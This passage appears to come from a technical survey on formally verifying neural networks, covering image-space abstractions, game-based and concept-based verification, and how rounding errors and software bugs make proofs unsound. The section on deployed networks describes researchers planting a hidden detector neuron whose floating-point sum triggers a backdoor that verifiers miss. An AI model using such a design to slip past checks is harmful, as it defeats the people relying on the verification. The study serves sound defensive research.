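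AbstractSplat bounds the images but not a network's response to them. To complete the proof, a network verifier would have to take these bounds as its input region. AbstractSplat's linear bounds depend on the camera position, so a verifier could in principle use them the way it uses DeepG's lines for rotations.

Unlike methods that use a trained generator, this one proves part of the coverage premise, because it includes the model's view from every camera position in the range. The remaining premise is that the model looks like the real place from all these positions. The proof would not apply where a blob is in the wrong place, a wall was never photographed, or a car has parked since the photographs were taken. Li and colleagues also allow the blobs' properties to vary within limits, which could cover some of these differences if someone established how large they are.

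### Choosing features in a game

Another way to use meaning in the check is to group the pixels of a given image into features, such as the sky, a tree or a cat. Two related papers describe the search for a counterexample as a game on these features. The first, *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017), uses SIFT, a standard image-processing method, to find distinctive points in the image. The first player picks one of these points. The second player picks pixels near it and makes them lighter or darker. They take turns until the network's answer changes or the image has changed too much.

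The first player always tries to reach a misclassified image with as little change as possible. The second player may help, hinder or choose at random. Wicker and colleagues explore the game with Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many random games and spends more time on the promising moves. The search only runs the network, so it needs no access to the weights. It is mainly for finding counterexamples quickly, and failing to find one within a time limit does not prove that none exists.

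The second paper, Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, divides all the pixels among the features, so that each pixel belongs to exactly one. The second player always wants the smallest change, and the first player's aim determines what the game measures:

- If both players cooperate, the result is the maximum safe radius, which is the distance from the original image to the nearest counterexample. Since the features together contain every pixel, this is a statement about the whole image.
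- If the first player tries to prevent a misclassification, the result measures how robust the most robust feature is. A proof that this feature is safe is a narrowed claim, because it covers only changes inside the feature.

In one illustration, an image has four features. An attacker who can change any pixel needs to change two to succeed. An attacker limited to the sky or the cat needs to change three, one limited to the trees needs four, and one limited to the grass needs five. The safe radius is two pixels, and the robustness of the best feature, the grass, is five.

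To get a guarantee from a finite game, the players may change each input only in steps of a fixed size τ, so they can reach only the points of a grid. The inputs between grid points are covered by a Lipschitz argument. Suppose that ħ₁ and ħ₂ limit how fast the score of the network's answer and the score of a rival answer can change. If the answer leads by g at a grid point, then at a distance s from that point, it still leads by at least g − (ħ₁ + ħ₂)s. With n inputs and Euclidean distance, every input in the region lies within ½√n·τ of a grid point. The answer therefore can't change anywhere in the region around a grid point if

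½√n · τ ≤ g / (ħ₁ + ħ₂)

for every rival answer. Wu and colleagues prove that if this holds at all the grid points, the nearest counterexample on the grid is at most ½√n·τ further away than the true nearest one. The Lipschitz constants are a side condition. They may be larger than necessary, but if they are too small, the guarantee fails.

This condition is very strict for images. With 784 pixels, ½√n is 14, so the network must give the same answer everywhere within 14 grid steps of each grid point. Neighbouring grid points are one step apart, so they must all have the same answer, and the region then contains no counterexamples. With Euclidean distance, we can therefore use the theorem to prove a region safe, but not to measure the distance to a counterexample there.

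The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so Wu and colleagues compute bounds that gradually tighten instead of solving the game. Tree search gives an upper bound on the safe radius, because any counterexample it finds is real. A second search explores the grid outwards from the original image and uses the Lipschitz constants to give a lower bound. For one handwritten 4, they report that after a few iterations the lower bound was 0.012 and the upper bound was 2.84, more than 200 times as large. As the search tree grew, a single iteration for the lower bound could take hours. In a competitive game on a photo of a ship with ten features, the bounds were closer, at 0.48 and 1.75.

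### Stating properties in words

Features defined by pixels still don't let a user state that a network should call something a truck because it has wheels. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, introduce a language called Con_spec for such properties. A typical one is

predict(truck) ⟹ wheels > ears

which means that whenever the classifier's answer is "truck", the concept "wheels" is more strongly present in the image than the concept "ears".

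Mangal and colleagues define "more strongly present" mathematically using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns an image or text into a list of 512 numbers, called its representation, and matching images and texts get representations that point in similar directions. For each concept, they average the representations of several captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", to get a direction. The strength of a concept in an image is the cosine of the angle between the concept's direction and the image's representation.

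Mangal and colleagues verify ResNet18, an image classifier with ten classes. Its early layers, the encoder, turn an image into 512 numbers, and a single linear layer, the head, turns these into one score per class. To connect ResNet18 to CLIP, they fit a linear map, plus a constant, from ResNet18's representation of an image to CLIP's. They then define the strength of a concept using the mapped representation, so CLIP's image encoder is no longer involved.

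This makes the check very small, because both the classifier's answer and the strength of each concept now depend only on the 512 numbers from ResNet18's encoder. Mangal and colleagues prove that a property holds for all images in a set exactly when it holds for the head on all the representations of those images. Comparing two cosines is also a linear condition, because both are divided by the length of the image's representation, which cancels out. A general-purpose solver can then look for a representation that the head classifies as a truck but in which ears are stronger than wheels. The solver took no more than a few seconds for each property.

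The theorem holds for any map because the map is part of the definition of a concept's strength, but a bad map would make the proved statement meaningless. To read the result as a statement about wheels, the user has to assume that CLIP's direction for "wheels" corresponds to wheels, and that the map translates ResNet18's representations correctly into CLIP's. Mangal and colleagues call the second condition faithful alignment and show that it fails for some images. For one photo of a plane, CLIP correctly answered "plane", but when given the mapped representation from ResNet18, it answered "ship", the same mistake as ResNet18. On test images, the map accounted for 78.6% of the variation in CLIP's representations.

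They checked the meaning of the concepts statistically. For each class, they listed pairs of a relevant and an irrelevant concept, 522 in all, and measured how often the relevant one was stronger in test images of that class. It usually was, but there were exceptions, such as pairs involving the concept "text" on trucks. For the formal proofs, they kept only pairs in which the relevant concept was stronger in more than 95% of training images.

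Another gap is in the input region. The theorem requires the set of representations that the encoder produces for all the images in question, but computing this set would mean bounding the whole encoder. Mangal and colleagues instead draw a box around the representations of a set of known images, from the lowest to the highest value of each of the 512 numbers. The representation of a new truck photo can fall outside this box, so the proof doesn't cover all trucks. The box also contains many combinations of values that no image produces, and these can cause false alarms.

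The false alarms were the main obstacle. When one box covered all the images that ResNet18 classifies as trucks, the solver found violations, so Mangal and colleagues reported the size of the worst violation for each property. Leaving out misclassified images made the boxes smaller and the violations less severe. Splitting a class into about ten groups of images that activate similar neurons reduced the violations further, and some properties then held in some of the boxes. Every property held in three boxes, but each of these contained only a single representation.

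## How rounding errors, gaps and software bugs can invalidate a reduced proof

The reductions described so far assume exact arithmetic and bug-free code. Real verifiers are complex programs, and most use floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits in double precision and 7 in single precision. Rounding or a bug can make a verifier skip inputs that the reduction is meant to cover, or accept a box whose computed bound is wrong.

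### An unchecked sliver

Suppose a program rounds every result to three decimals and cuts the region [0, 1] into three equal pieces. It computes a width of 0.333 and gets the pieces [0, 0.333], [0.333, 0.666] and [0.666, 0.999]. No piece contains inputs above 0.999. The network 1000 · ReLU(x − 0.999) outputs 0 on all three pieces but 1 at x = 1, so the program would wrongly report a proof that the output never exceeds 0.5.

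Rounding outwards prevents this. The program rounds each piece's lower limit down and its upper limit up, which gives [0, 0.334], [0.333, 0.667] and [0.666, 1]. The slight overlaps are harmless in an ordinary proof, but the probability bounds of PV would count them twice. The program can instead store each cut point once, use it for both neighbouring pieces, and keep the region's original end points. This works even if the cut isn't at exactly one third.

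Clipping must also round outward so that it keeps every unproved input. If the linear bound is 3x − 2, the unproved inputs are those up to 2/3, so the new upper limit must be rounded up to 0.667. A limit of 0.666 would discard inputs that the verifier has not proved safe. When the verifier bounds the output, it must likewise round lower limits down and upper limits up.

### Symmetry and the order of additions

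The floating-point result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In double precision, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.6. A DeepSets network adds one term per input, so reordering its inputs can change its output slightly, even though the network is exactly invariant in real arithmetic.

The difference between evaluation orders can also be large. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. Evaluated from left to right, the result is 0, because double precision cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³. If the order is changed to 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, the result is 1.

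A check of sorted inputs alone could therefore miss a violation at an unsorted input. One remedy is to sort the inputs before the network receives them, as long as the software then always adds the terms in the same order. Another is to prove a limit on the rounding difference and require that much extra margin. Some symmetries still hold exactly after rounding. The absolute-value network keeps its symmetry because changing a number's sign causes no rounding error and swapping the two terms of a sum doesn't change the result.

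### The ideal network and the deployed one

Most verifiers that handle rounding carefully are designed to give correct bounds on the ideal network, which computes with real numbers. The deployed network is a different function. Its output depends on the precision, the hardware, the software library and even the number of images processed at once, since all of these can affect the order of additions. Szász and colleagues call a verifier practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the deployed network can produce. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't achieve this, because the bounds would still be for the ideal network.

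Interval bound propagation is provably sound for a deployed network if it uses the same precision, rounding and order of additions as that network. If the order is unknown or varies from run to run, the intervals can miss possible outputs.

To test existing verifiers, they added a hidden "detector" neuron to a network for handwritten digits. The neuron adds up fixed numbers, and the result reveals the precision or the order of additions. In some environments, this result switches on a backdoor that changes the network's answers, and accuracy falls from 98.11% to 0.11%. In the table, ω is 2⁵³ in double precision and 2²⁴ in single precision, the point at which adding 1 stops having an effect:

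| Network | Sum in the detector neuron | Verifiers misled |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | ω + 1 − ω | all eight |
| Order1 | four times ω/4, then 1, then four times −ω/4, all repeated 15 times | none |
| Order2 | 512 times 2/512, then ω − ω | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN |
| Order3 | 512 times 1, then ω − ω | all eight |

The only methods that Order2 did not mislead were DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, since nothing in these methods guarantees it.

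Order3 shows how a verifier can reach a wrong result. Adding the terms from left to right gives exactly 512, so a verifier that uses this order computes the interval [512, 512]. If a machine adds ω first, each 1 added afterwards is lost to rounding and the result is 0, which activates the backdoor. Splitting the input region cannot reveal this error, because the detector neuron receives the same numbers for every input.

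Three of the four backdoor designs worked in practice. On one graphics processor, Order1 had an accuracy of 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time. The fourth design, Order3, showed no failure in the eight environments tested, so the failure that the verifiers missed there is possible but unobserved. All these networks were deliberately sabotaged, and the experiment doesn't measure how often an ordinary network's proof fails after deployment. But a proof with a very small margin gives little assurance unless the user knows how the deployed software does its calculations. Running that software on every point of a rounded input grid avoids the problem if the software gives the same result each time.

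### Planted counterexamples

A bug can produce a false proof even when rounding is harmless, and the error is hard to detect when nobody knows the right answer. On one benchmark in a 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported every problem as proved and no tool found a counterexample, but Marabou's proofs later turned out to be unsound.

For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained networks with known counterexamples that are hard to find. For each chosen input, they picked a point near a corner of the surrounding box. They trained the network to misclassify this point by a small margin and to correctly classify the points found by repeated attacks. Then they ran much stronger attacks on each network and kept only the counterexamples that these missed. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. The benchmark also contains ordinary problems,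 so developers can't assume that every property is false.

Three of the four verifiers tested produced false proofs:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on networks that average over small windows of the input. With neuron splitting, both "proved" all ten false properties on two such networks. With input splitting, α,β-CROWN "proved" seven and NeuralSAT four.
- The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 29 false properties, on a network with tanh activations and on two vision transformers. Its developers suspected the connection to an external solver, but the exact cause remained unknown.
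- PyRAT produced no false proofs, and neither did the 2024 version of Marabou, though neither could handle the vision transformers.

The first bug, since fixed, was in auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use to compute bounds. The library treated every averaging window as if it moved by its own width, and gave wrong bounds without warning when a window moved by a different amount. Because both tools relied on this library, their agreement was weak evidence that either was right. Even if their boxes covered the whole region, the proof could be invalid because the bounds inside the boxes were wrong.

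A tool that passes the benchmark may still have bugs. For example, it could leave a gap of 10⁻¹⁶ between two boxes, which would almost certainly not contain any of the planted points.

### Penalties in the competition

With VNN-COMP's 10 points for a correct answer and 150-point penalty for a wrong one, a tool that guesses "proved" gains points on average if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. The penalty also depends on another tool finding a valid counterexample, and in 2025 rounding made it unclear which ones were valid. Kaulen and colleagues found that some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they published two sets of scores. The strict scores required an exact violation when the organisers reran the network, and the others allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The choice had a large effect on some results:

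| Tool and benchmark | Wrong answers, strict | Points, strict | Wrong answers, with tolerance | Points, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT, SoundnessBench | 0 | 420 | 12 | −1,500 |
| CORA, SoundnessBench | 0 | 180 | 18 | −2,700 |
| NNV, CIFAR-100 | 0 | 1,900 | 19 | −1,140 |
| SobolBox, safenlp | 21 | 6,950 | 403 | −54,170 |

Every property in that year's SoundnessBench was false by design, so 30 false proofs earned points under the strict rule. SobolBox samples the network instead of bounding it, and its developer describes its "proved" answers as unsound.

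A tolerance that also applies to the input region enlarges it, which can make a true property false. One tool could then correctly prove the original property while another presents a "counterexample" from outside the original region. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required every counterexample to lie exactly inside the region. If its output violates the property exactly in a fixed software environment, the counterexample can be used to penalise a tool that reported a proof. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that found the counterexample gets full points, but no other tool loses points.

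Under these rules, the winner, α,β-CROWN, had one wrong answer, which was on SoundnessBench. NeuralSAT had 94, including eight on SoundnessBench. These counts include missing counterexamples, so not all of the wrong answers are false proofs. The organisers of both competitions say they eventually want to require tools to submit proofs.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can record its reasoning so that a small independent program, called a proof checker, can check it. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced this for the verifier Marabou. The record is a tree in which each branching point is a split and each leaf is a subproblem with a proof that it has no counterexample. The checker confirms that the branches at each split cover all cases and that the proof at each leaf is valid.

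Marabou's trees record neuron splits, but the same format works for input splitting. A cut produces the cases xᵢ ≤ c and xᵢ ≥ c, and the checker only has to confirm that both use the same c. This check would catch the sliver in the first example.

At a leaf, the proof is a list of multipliers. Suppose that x lies in [0, 1], that z = 2x + 1 and y = z + x on this leaf, and that a counterexample needs y ≤ 0. The two equations can be written as z − 2x = 1 and y − z − x = 0, which add up to y − 3x = 1. But if y ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, then y − 3x is at most 0, so the multipliers 1 and 1 prove that no counterexample exists on this leaf. Finding multipliers can require a lot of computation, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. If rounding errors made the verifier wrongly rule out a counterexample at a leaf, the check fails there.

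The checker must also be reliable. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point numbers, so it can make rounding errors. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) presents a separate checker that avoids these errors by using arbitrary-precision arithmetic. This checker is written in Imandra, a system for programming and mathematical proof. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes how the checker's data format enforces the structure of the proof tree.

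These proofs can be extremely large, partly because the verifier also records intermediate results that it may never use, such as a tighter limit on one neuron. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, trace which of these results each leaf depends on and delete the rest. Across their benchmarks, their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to the running time of a verifier that already produces proofs, so this overhead doesn't include the time spent producing them.

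A checked proof is still about the ideal network, so it doesn't rule out the deployment failures above. It also covers only what the tree contains. If the verifier used a symmetry to skip half the region, the checker needs a proof of that symmetry too. For a generator, the checker can confirm that the boxes cover the latent variables, but not that the generated images cover the real ones.

### Proving the partitioning program correct

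A checker tests one result at a time, but *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proves in advance that a method of cutting boxes is correct for every input region. The method comes from VeRAPAk, a verifier written in Python that can call different programs to prove properties or search for counterexamples. Its partitioning engine chooses M dimensions, usually the widest, and cuts each into d equal parts. For example, it cuts a 10 × 8 rectangle into 16 pieces of 2.5 × 2 when M = 2 and d = 4.

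They wrote a model of the engine in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic prover. The prover confirmed that the engine always produces exactly dᴹ pieces, that each lies inside the original box, that no two overlap except at their edges, and that their volumes add up to the original volume. These facts rule out a gap in any box with positive volume, because the gap would also have positive volume.

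Proving that the loop ends takes a separate argument, because a program using exact real numbers could keep cutting boxes forever. Davis and colleagues therefore limit how many more times each box can be cut, based on the smallest positive single-precision number, 2⁻¹⁴⁹. For five inputs of width 1, halved one at a time, the limit is 5 × 149 = 745 cuts in a row. This limit proves that the loop ends, but a full tree of that depth would have 2⁷⁴⁵ boxes. The loop can also end with some boxes still undecided.

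The model allows the called verifier to return "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown" for any box, so termination doesn't depend on its answers. Soundness depends on them because the proof assumes the verifier returns "safe" only when every input in the box is safe. The averaging bug in auto_LiRPA would violate this assumption. The proof also assumes that the sorting function that ranks the dimensions works correctly.

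The Dafny model uses exact real numbers, but VeRAPAk runs in Python with floating-point numbers. Davis and colleagues tested the Python code on 100,000 generated regions and found no violations of the proved properties. To avoid false alarms from rounding, the tests allowed relative errors of about 10⁻⁴, so a gap of up to roughly 0.01% of the region's volume could go undetected.

The published pseudocode can leave a tiny gap between pieces. It computes the start of each piece by multiplication and the end by adding the width to the start. If a program follows it in double precision and cuts [0, 1] into ten pieces, the sixth piece ends at 0.6 and the seventh starts at 0.6000000000000001. No double-precision number lies between the two, so no double-precision input can fall in the gap. But the pieces no longer cover every real number in the region, which is the property proved in Dafny. Using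 the end of each piece as the start of the next would close the gap.
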